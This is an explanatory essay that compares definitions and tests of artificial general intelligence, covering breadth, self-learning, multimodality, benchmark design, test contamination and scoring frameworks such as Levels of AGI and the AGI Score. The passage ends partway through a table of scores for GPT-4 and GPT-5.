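# Generality, self-learning and multimodality as criteria for judging whether an AI system is general

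## What the three criteria are and who uses them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. People who disagree about whether a system is general are often using different definitions, but three properties recur in these definitions. Generality (or breadth) is the ability to work across a broad range of tasks, self-learning is the ability to acquire new skills by itself, and multimodality is the ability to handle several kinds of input, such as text, images and sound.

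General AI is usually contrasted with narrow AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, by the computer scientists Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, gives some old examples of narrow systems: MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatments, and IBM's Deep Blue, which only played chess. In their view, a general system can do things nobody planned for, while a narrow system does only what its engineers trained it to do. Training a narrow system on more tasks leaves it narrow, because the engineers still had to think of each one. On that basis, they argued in 2023 that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were already AGI. Others said the same of newer systems in September 2026.

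Researchers disagree about whether narrow and general AI differ in kind or only in degree. *Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in the Internet of Things (IoT)* (2023) quotes a "core AGI hypothesis", widely shared among AGI researchers, that broad intelligence is qualitatively different from narrow intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises work by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to a two-way split and propose five levels of generality, based on how many different tasks a system has mastered. Levels are probably more useful for judging real systems, since most of the interesting cases fall somewhere in the middle.

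### Where the term comes from

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) treats this as its first use. Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation. Gubrud's examples include organising a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. This description already included breadth and a kind of learning. It did not specify any kinds of input, though a system piloting an airplane would presumably need some.

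The phrase caught on only later, through Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, a future cofounder of the AI company DeepMind. Sources disagree about the date. Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, put it in 2001, but according to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Goertzel popularised the term in 2007 at Legg's suggestion. The difference may be explained by the 2007 publication of *Artificial General Intelligence*, a book Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin.

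It is clearer why the term "artificial general intelligence" was introduced than when. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that some researchers thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess and wanted a name for its original goal. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the name as an insult to everyone else in the field and points out that many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance it.

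The original goal included physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and also grease a car. The "coffee test", usually credited to Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Robots continued to have trouble with doorknobs and laundry, and by Mitchell's account the common definitions were then narrowed to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Most modern definitions leave out touch and movement partly because machines were bad at them, which affects any verdict about generality.

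### What each criterion means

Breadth is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a stated standard. The standard matters as much as the range, because a program can attempt every kind of question and answer them all badly. Morris and colleagues raise this objection to the 2023 claim that AGI had arrived. They argue that a model that can write code or do mathematics, but is not reliably correct, does not yet perform well enough across its range of tasks.

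Self-learning means acquiring new skills with little or no help from people. It differs from breadth, though the two are easily confused. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate the difference by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly but cannot do much yet, while the adult can do far more, mostly thanks to experience. The answer depends on whether intelligence is judged by present skills or by the ability to gain new ones.

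Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, contrasts two views of AI. Minsky defined it in 1968 as machines doing tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. The other view, which goes back to John McCarthy, another founder of the field, is that machines should handle tasks they have never seen and were not prepared for. Minsky's view dominated for a long time. Chollet notes that until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often did not mention learning at all.

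Most present-day AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. These systems learn through training, which adjusts the weights. In supervised learning, the training data pair each input with the right output, and the network learns to reproduce the outputs. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things and receives a score. Once training ends, the developer normally freezes the weights and releases the model.

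A released model can still learn from its context, which is all the input it has when it answers: the question, the conversation so far, and any accompanying documents or pictures. A model shown three rounds of an invented word game, for example, may play the fourth correctly. This is called in-context learning, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give it a lot of weight because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task that someone can describe. However, the model's weights don't change, so the skill is lost when the conversation ends unless other software has saved notes. Whether this counts as learning is one of the main disagreements about AGI.

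*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) defines learning as acquiring knowledge, skills or behaviours through experience, study or instruction, so being taught counts as learning. Self-learning, or learning "by itself", requires more independence than that, but not total independence. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* reports the objection that people still formulate the problem for today's systems, choose the network's design and prepare the data. Human children also get a lot of help, so it makes sense to ask how much help a system needs and what kind.

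A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, video, sound or touch. Multimodality is the ability to take in several of them and use them together, as a person does when listening to a speaker while reading a chart on the screen. Using them together is the harder part. A program might be able to caption photographs and transcribe speech but not connect the two.

Of the three criteria, multimodality has the weakest claim to be about intelligence. Legg and Hutter want a definition that isn't limited to particular senses, and the history of testing gives them some support. Rats learn certain relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, so a test that relies on sight would underrate them. The psychologist David Wechsler added nonverbal problems to intelligence tests because the older, verbal ones put deaf people at a disadvantage. Nobody concludes that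 a deaf person lacks general intelligence. The best argument for requiring multimodality is that it broadens the range of tasks a system can do. Latif, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *AGI*, point out that real situations usually involve several modalities at once, and a system that cannot see will fail at every task that depends on a picture, however well it handles language.

None of these three descriptions explains how to test a system. Operationalising a concept means turning it into a procedure for measuring it. In AI, that procedure is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of inputs with known right answers on which developers run their systems and compare the scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) operationalises a concept in full. It starts with the informal idea of an AI that matches a well-educated adult, breaks that idea down into abilities that psychologists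 already measure in people, and specifies tasks for each.

Tests for general intelligence nearly always leave out part of what they are meant to measure. The coffee test is a workable procedure, but a robot that can only make coffee would pass it. Morris and colleagues have a similar worry about the psychologist Gary Marcus's list of five tasks, which includes understanding a film and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Failing some of the tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing them all would show that it is.

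### Who asks for what

These three criteria recur together in accounts of AGI, usually as part of a longer list, but no standard definition consists of exactly these three. The closest match is the scorecard that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig propose, which has five headings: topics, tasks, modalities, languages and "instructability", meaning the ability to take up a new task from a description or a few examples. Latif and colleagues name six core elements of AGI: learning, multimodal input, planning, language, reasoning and an overall cognitive architecture. *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), which proposes a route to AGI, requires competence at any cognitive task, some kind of sensory input and learning that mostly happens without a human in the loop, and adds several conditions on how the learning should work. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence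 (AGI)*, report near-unanimous agreement on a list that includes flexible use of knowledge, autonomous learning and memory. The list does not include modality, although they have high hopes for multimodal models.

These three criteria are probably used because each is something people mean by the word "general". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in machine learning. They include variety of tasks, the capacity to be trained for any task (as opposed to the ability to perform many predefined ones), and variety in input and output data, including modality. Someone who calls a system general may mean any of these, or may shift from one to another within a paragraph.

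The table below sorts eight well-known definitions. The wording of Goertzel's definition and of the one in the OpenAI Charter, the company's 2018 mission statement, is quoted from Blili-Hamelin and colleagues. Pei Wang's definition is taken from *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025), which builds on it. Legg and Hutter, Wang, and Chollet define intelligence, and AGI only by extension. "Implies" means that a definition does not state the criterion but would be hard to satisfy without meeting it.

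| Definition | In one line | Broad range of tasks | Learning new skills | Several kinds of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Requires | Implies | Rejects any fixed set of senses |
| Goertzel | General scope, with good generalisation across goals and contexts | Requires | Implies, loosely | Leaves out |
| Wang | Adaptation with limited resources | Implies | Requires | Leaves out |
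| OpenAI Charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Requires, in terms of paid work | Leaves out | Leaves out |
| Chollet | Efficiency at acquiring new skills | Requires, as the scope of the learning | Requires | Leaves out |
| Morris and colleagues | Levels of performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks | Requires | Requires | Leaves out; physical ability is optional |
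| Hendrycks and colleagues | Versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Requires | Requires, mainly as storing new information | Requires text, sight and hearing; leaves out touch |
| Bennett | Adapts at least as generally as a human scientist | Requires | Requires | Leaves out |

All eight definitions include breadth, stated or implied. Seven include learning, and five of those state it outright. Only Hendrycks and colleagues require several kinds of input, so theirs is the only one of the eight to require all three criteria, and even they ask that the system store new information rather than that it learn unaided. Someone who refuses to call a system general because it handles only text is therefore relying on a minority requirement, though eight definitions are not a survey of the field. The refusal may still be right, but it needs an argument from breadth that identifies the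 tasks the system fails because it cannot see or hear.

Several cells in the table are debatable. Legg and Hutter never say that an agent must learn, but they assume it will meet situations it could not have anticipated, and it could not realistically do well across many of those without learning. Bennett thinks Wang's definition implies breadth in a similar way, since a system that adapts well can satisfy goals in many environments. Bennett also holds that claims about software make no sense apart from the body and surroundings it works in, so the empty input cell in that row does not mean that senses are irrelevant. The Charter could be read as requiring robots, since much paid work involves seeing and handling objects, but Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant this because the company closed its robotics division in 2021.

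The Charter's definition is one of several based on what AI does in the economy. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that tests AI models, defines AGI more strictly, as AI that can take over nearly all non-physical work and do it as well as an expert, including complex projects lasting months. An extreme case is a reported agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. This definition includes none of the three criteria, and a narrow system could meet it if it were profitable enough.

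Some researchers would not fill in the table. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people, because different problems require different abilities, and those abilities can conflict. Gopnik's example is that the flexibility that helps young children learn quickly also makes them poor long-term planners. If Gopnik is right, a single grade for generality will hide trade-offs, which is a good reason to keep the criteria separate. It is a weaker reason to abandon them, since we can ask how many tasks a system handles without assuming that a single underlying faculty handles them all.

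### AlphaZero, GPT-3 and Gato

Three older systems best show that the criteria are separate, because each met some of them and clearly failed the others.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is one of the purest examples of self-learning in AI. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, but no human games to copy. It started with random moves, played against itself, and adjusted its weights according to who won. Within a day of training, it was beating the strongest existing programs. But it could only play board games, and DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, so the network that played chess could not play Go.

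GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had the opposite profile. This language model with 175 billion weights could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code without separate training for each task. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, but it did not retain what it learned beyond that context, because OpenAI had fixed its weights before release. It handled only text, as Mumuni and Mumuni note.

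In 2022, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network with a single set of weights that could caption images, chat, play Atari video games and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks, and it was well ahead of the other two systems in breadth and modality. But it worked out hardly any of this for itself, because DeepMind used supervised learning, mostly training it to imitate recordings of other AI systems that had already mastered the tasks. By Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard, Gato would count as narrow despite its 604 tasks, because engineers had chosen every one.

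So a system can teach itself without being broad, be broad without seeing or hearing, and take in many kinds of input without teaching itself anything. These three older systems were easy to classify because what they lacked was obvious. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 accept pictures and often speech, attempt nearly any task a user can put into words, and learn at least some new ones along the way. With these systems, people disagree about what counts as passing each criterion. For generality, they disagree about which tasks a system must do and how well. For self-learning, they disagree about to whom a skill must be new, how much help the system may have in learning it, and how long the system must retain it. For multimodality, one question is whether a system that answers a question about a picture needed the picture to do so.

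## Choosing the tasks that stand for general ability

No test can include every task, so a tester has to pick some to stand for the rest. A test's task distribution is the set of tasks it draws on and the weight each one carries. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines generality as average performance over a stated task distribution, within a stated budget of computing power, memory, time and tools. On this view, the claim that a system is an AGI is undefined until someone specifies the distribution.

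### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a test contains two kinds of task, office work and unfamiliar puzzles. System A scores 90 on the office work and 40 on the puzzles, and system B scores 75 and 70. Which system is better depends on how much weight the puzzles get.

| Weight on puzzles | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.0 | 74.5 | A |
| 32% | 74.0 | 73.4 | A |
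| 35% | 72.5 | 73.25 | B |
| 50% | 65.0 | 72.5 | B |

The lead changes when the puzzles carry a third of the weight, even though neither system's performance has changed. If A had beaten B on both kinds of task, no choice of weights could have put B ahead, so it makes sense to check for that before arguing about weights.

Majumdar also proves that a very small change in the distribution can overturn a yes-or-no verdict, because a system may fail badly on a small group of tasks. If the score is a plain average out of 100, moving 3% of the weight can't change it by more than 3 points. The result therefore matters most when a system has only just passed. A careful tester would report how far the weights must move before the verdict changes.

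### Every computable environment

The most ambitious option is to include every task. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that acts in an environment and receives an observation and a reward in return. Almost any game, exam or job fits this format. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it keeps the coins if it is right. Guessing "one" is best if the coins are fair, but a clever agent would eventually notice if they weren't.

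Their measure, universal intelligence, adds up an agent's rewards across all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is a single environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and that never pay out a total reward above 1.
- V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.
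- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2 to the power −K(μ) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because they think intelligence involves preferring simple explanations. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test.

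This choice gives some sensible results. Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among many and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded would score higher. But the measure also gives most of its weight to very simple environments. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine the score. Drafting a contract in English would presumably take far more than 100 bits to specify, so it would have almost no effect on the score.

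Nobody can calculate the score, either. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are offering a definition and expect practical tests only to approximate it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) also describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

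The length of a program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter call the chosen language, or strictly the idealised computer that runs it, the reference machine. Changing the reference machine changes complexities by at most a fixed number of bits, which they find reassuring, but the number of bits is an exponent in their formula, so a shift of only 10 bits changes a task's weight by a factor of about 1,000.

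Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the choice of weights can largely determine an agent's score. They construct a valid set of weights that puts 99.9% of the weight on a single environment, where one first move earns the maximum reward forever and another earns nothing. An agent that makes the right first move scores above 0.999, and one that makes the wrong move scores below 0.001. They also prove that for any program, even one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. They regard such choices as unnatural but report that the search for a "natural" reference machine has so far failed. So even a measure that covers every environment depends on the tester's choice of weights.

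### What the no-free-lunch theorem shows

People who doubt that general intelligence is possible often cite the no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s. Roughly, these state that all learning methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives a proof that requires only counting. If a learner has seen the answers to the first two of four yes-or-no questions, there are four possible ways to answer the other two, all consistent with what it has seen. The third answer is yes in two of these and no in the other two, so either guess is right in exactly half the cases. In general, with n questions, k possible answers to each and m answers already seen, k^(n−m) sets of answers remain possible, and each possible answer to an unseen question appears in k^(n−m−1) of them.

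Researchers often choose between learning methods by testing each on held-back data and keeping the best. Under the theorem, keeping the *worst* method would work equally well, averaged over all possible problems, as David Wolpert, who proved the early versions, notes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). No scientist would do that, so scientists evidently don't believe that all possible problems are equally likely.

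The sceptical argument fails at that assumption. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint study the version of the theorem for search problems, where the aim is to find a good solution among many candidates. They report that, for a finite set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds only if shuffling the scores among the candidates in any way always produces another problem in the set. They think sets of practical problems are unlikely to have this property. For instance, the lengths of a delivery company's routes aren't assigned at random.

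Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that nearly all the learning problems in the theorem's average are noise, with no description much shorter than the data themselves. Real data usually have short descriptions, and data from quite different fields share some of the same structure. In one experiment, they rearranged tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned patterns that also applied to new data.

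Wolpert would accept some of this but warns that knowing real problems aren't evenly spread doesn't tell you which method suits them. A method does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to, and someone has to argue for that alignment or test it.

The theorem rules out a system that is good at every conceivable problem, but one system could still handle all the tasks people care about if those tasks have enough in common. It also doesn't undermine Legg and Hutter's measure, because that measure gives simple environments much more weight than complex ones.

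### Human cognitive abilities

A more practical option is to base the tasks on human abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues do this with ten abilities taken from a psychological theory. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published its own list of ten, which it calls faculties, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. The list draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science.

| Faculty | What it covers |
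|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in and processing sensory information |
| Generation | Producing text, speech, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions |
| Metacognition | Monitoring and controlling one's own thinking |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting impulses, switching between approaches |
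| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular subjects |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding suitably |

The first eight are building blocks, and the last two combine them. DeepMind hypothesizes that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The framework concerns only what a system can accomplish, so the system doesn't have to work like a brain.

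In the first of three stages, testers run the system on a broad set of tasks for each faculty. They should keep the questions private, have an independent party check the tasks and results, and vary the difficulty and format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score.

Second, they give the same tasks to people, with the same instructions and tools. DeepMind proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Majumdar complains that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ so much. Specifying a sample partly answers this by fixing a meaning, though other testers could reasonably choose a different sample.

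The third step is to work out what percentage of the human sample the system outperforms on each faculty and report the ten results as a cognitive profile. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample on each. This is a high standard, since few people are above the median on everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,024 would beat the median on all ten. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real proportion would be higher, but still well short of half.

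Tools complicate the choice of tasks. DeepMind recommends testing the whole system, including any tools that come with it, because that is what people will use. But a system that can search the web will do well on a test of historical knowledge without remembering any history. Giving the human participants web access makes the comparison fairer, though the test then no longer measures memory.

The paper gives three hypothetical profiles but no scores for real systems. It describes existing tests as inadequate, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When DeepMind announced the framework, it invited outsiders to help fill these gaps through a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. The competition offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four faculties and executive functions, with results scheduled for June 1, 2026. These tests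 could supply missing parts of the framework, but the competition could not by itself show how close any system is to AGI.

Researchers also still need to show that the faculties predict success at real tasks, as DeepMind acknowledges. It is plausible, for example, that a system with poor planning will struggle with long projects. Until researchers demonstrate such links, a tester who uses this list is assuming that what matters in people also matters in machines.

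### The argument that human breadth is the wrong target

In December 2025, the AI researcher and Turing Award winner Yann LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors set out his argument at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues).

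One argument against using human abilities as the standard is that people are specialists who can't see their own limits. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, such as walking and recognising objects, and we call these abilities general because they are the ones we have. The main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but ordinary computers beat him easily, so on this view he is good at chess only by human standards. If people aren't general, a definition of AGI based on human abilities doesn't describe generality.

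Goldfeder and colleagues also think that specialised systems will outperform general ones. A system with limited resources that has to learn many unrelated tasks will have less for each, and training on one task can make a network worse at another. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on one problem. They don't think the same AI should both predict protein shapes and fold laundry.

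They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis replied that LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every computable environment, which nobody claims people have. Hassabis argues that brains are "extremely general" because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

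I would not rest much on either of these arguments, but for different reasons.

An ordinary laptop with unlimited time and memory could also compute anything computable, but nobody would call a laptop generally intelligent. The "tiny sliver" argument has the opposite fault. Work by Goldblum and colleagues suggests that nearly all the problems outside the sliver are noise with no pattern to learn, so being unable to solve them is hardly a limitation.

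The chess example confuses breadth with excellence. Carlsen loses to computers, but he can play chess, learn languages and drive a car, and the claim that people are general is about that range. "General" doesn't usually mean "universal". The argument about resources may well show that the best protein-folding system will be a specialist, but a system can be general without being the best at anything.

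SAI doesn't remove the need to choose tasks, either. A system that can learn to beat humans at any human task would have to be extraordinarily broad in what it can learn, rather than in what it can already do. To measure how fast it learns, a tester still has to decide which tasks it should learn. Goldfeder and colleagues limit these to tasks with "utility" but leave others to define the term. Their strongest point is the narrower one that a test built only from human abilities will miss valuable things that machines can do and people can't.

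### Paid work

One way to define utility is by what people will pay for. Goldfeder and colleagues trace this idea to the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do the jobs people are paid to do. The OpenAI Charter's definition takes a similar approach.

Real work is an attractive source of test tasks because people want those tasks done. The tasks also tend to require several abilities at once, whereas a cognitive test deliberately isolates one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* treats the two kinds of test as complementary. For example, a trial on real work can show that a system fails at month-end accounts, and cognitive tests may help explain why.

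A tester who weights tasks by pay adopts the labour market's priorities. Unpaid work such as caring for one's own children gets no weight, even though a nanny's work does. The weights also change for reasons unrelated to intelligence. If software makes translation nearly free, translation loses most of its weight, and a system that is good at it looks less general. A system could also do the work that accounts for most pay while failing at a large number of poorly paid jobs, many of them physical.

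Goldfeder and colleagues object that such a definition can't be tested because the list of paid tasks keeps growing. The objection seems too strong, since a tester can sample from this year's jobs and put a date on the result.

### Tasks invented after the system was trained

The other three options let developers prepare for the test. Tasks invented after training make this much harder, and they suit people who think, as Chollet does, that intelligence is the ability to deal with what you weren't prepared for. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are the best-known example.

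A tester can create a new task simply by changing the rules of an old one. Legg and Hutter remark that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. An ordinary chess match would not show this difference.

A tester who chooses new tasks has to treat existing skills as weak evidence of general ability. A system that can do every present-day office job but struggles with strange puzzles would score badly, as system A does in the example above when the puzzles count for half. Newness is also a matter of degree. People invent puzzles by adapting ones they know, so if a system was trained on enough old puzzles, the new ones may resemble some of them.

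Hassabis has suggested a test that avoids this problem by withholding knowledge instead of inventing tasks. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (October 2026), he regards high scores on fixed tests, such as the SWE-bench programming test, as improvements on narrow tasks. In his "Einstein test", proposed in February 2026, an AI would have only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and would have to work out Einstein's 1905 results, including special relativity, without hints.

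Passing would be very strong evidence of original thought, but failing would be only weak evidence against human-level generality, since almost no human could pass. The test would also be hard to run properly, because a single modern footnote in the training data could reveal the answer.

### Keeping the questions out of the training data

That last problem is an example of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Developers train large models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many tests and their answers are public. A model can then recall an answer it could not have worked out.

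Having test questions in the training data can greatly inflate a model's score. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of question without having seen the answers, but 30 of the 100 questions on a test were in its training data and it remembers the answers. It gets those 30 right, plus 60% of the other 70, for a score of 72. No one could tell from the score alone that 12 of those points came from memory.

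Contamination matters more for claims about generality than for most other claims. When a tester uses 100 questions to stand for thousands of others, a remembered answer doesn't show whether the system can answer the rest. But a hospital that wants an AI to answer common medical questions may not care whether it remembers the answers or works them out.

The most direct remedy is a private test set, whose questions the tester never publishes. Contests with hidden test data use the same method, and Wolpert observes that nobody disputes the assumption behind them, even though it is hard to state mathematically. But outsiders can't check private questions for mistakes, which is one reason DeepMind wants an independent auditor. The questions can also stop being secret. If a company runs its model on its own computers, the tester has to send it the questions and trust the company not to train on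 them.

Testers can change the names, numbers or wording of a public test while keeping its difficulty the same. A sharp drop in the score suggests that the model had memorised the original. A steady score doesn't rule out memorisation, because the model may have memorised the method. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* counts familiarity with either the solution to a question or the strategy for solving it as contamination.

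Testers can also write new questions for each round or generate them with a program. A program can produce a practically unlimited number cheaply, but they all follow its templates, so a model trained on those templates has in effect trained on the test. Questions written by people are more varied but more expensive. They may also be harder than the old ones, which would lower a model's score even if it had memorised nothing. To check for this, testers can give the old and new questions to people who have seen neither. If those people do equally well on both sets but the model does much worse on the new one, contamination is the likely cause.

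## Turning many scores into a measure of breadth

To measure how broad a system is, a tester runs it on a well-chosen set of tasks and combines the scores into one result using a formula called an aggregation rule. These rules differ mainly in compensability, the degree to which a high score in one ability can offset a low score in another. For example, a school that averages pupils' marks lets them make up for bad French with good physics, while a school that requires a pass in every subject does not.

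### Counting the tasks a system does well enough

Levels of AGI, by Morris and colleagues, sets thresholds by the percentile a system reaches among adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. It also separates narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

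| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
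| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet |

The September 2025 version renamed the fourth level, formerly "Virtuoso", but kept its 2023 placement of chatbots. "None yet" is therefore not evidence about 2026 models.

Morris and colleagues rate a general system at the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023, they thought chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated chatbots Emerging overall.

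A threshold ignores how far a system is above or below it. Suppose system C is at the 55th percentile on all ten tasks in a test, while system D is at the 99th on five and the 45th on the other five. C is Competent at all ten tasks, but D is Competent at only five, so it doesn't qualify, even though its average percentile is 72 and C's is 55. This is arguably the right result for a measure of breadth, since D is worse than a typical skilled adult at half of the tasks. But you can't tell from D's level that it needs only a slight improvement to overtake C.

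The comparison with skilled adults also sets a high standard. Most people can't practise tax law or write software, so hardly anyone would be Competent at most tasks on a list with many specialised skills. A system could have a wider range of skills than any single person and still not be Competent at most of the tasks.

Morris and colleagues don't say what share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. A system that is Competent at 85 out of 100 tasks, for example, would be a Competent AGI if the pass mark were 80% but not if it were 90%.

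To support a claim that a system has reached a level, testers would have to keep adding new tasks until the only failures left were too specialised to matter in practice.

The levels are most useful for explaining why people disagree. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging level to the 2023 claim that AGI had already arrived, and the Exceptional level, three levels higher, to the OpenAI Charter's definition. Two people using different definitions could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system is an AGI.

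### Five grades instead of two columns

The Levels of AGI framework has several levels of performance but classifies breadth only as narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) uses five grades of breadth, plus a zero for systems that can't do any task, because forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is.

| Grade | What the system can do | Their examples |
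|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A group of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving cars |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | None given |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None given |

This is an improvement for systems like Waymo's. A car that plans routes, avoids obstacles and follows traffic rules has a wider range than a program that only plays Go, but "Levels of AGI" would class both as narrow.

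The grades are less helpful for chatbots. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could operate a computer and reasoned better than ChatGPT-3.5, yet both receive a G.3. The next grade requires a majority of domains, but there is no agreed list of them. Counting law, medicine and accounting as three domains rather than one may change whether a system reaches a majority.

Grades also depend on what counts as one system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give mastery of board games as an example of G.2. AlphaZero mastered three board games, but it used a separate network for each, and each network would be G.1 on its own.

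### The AGI Score

Hendrycks and colleagues use an average, the AGI Score, which draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory rests on more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as finding a path through a maze, at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

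The score has ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
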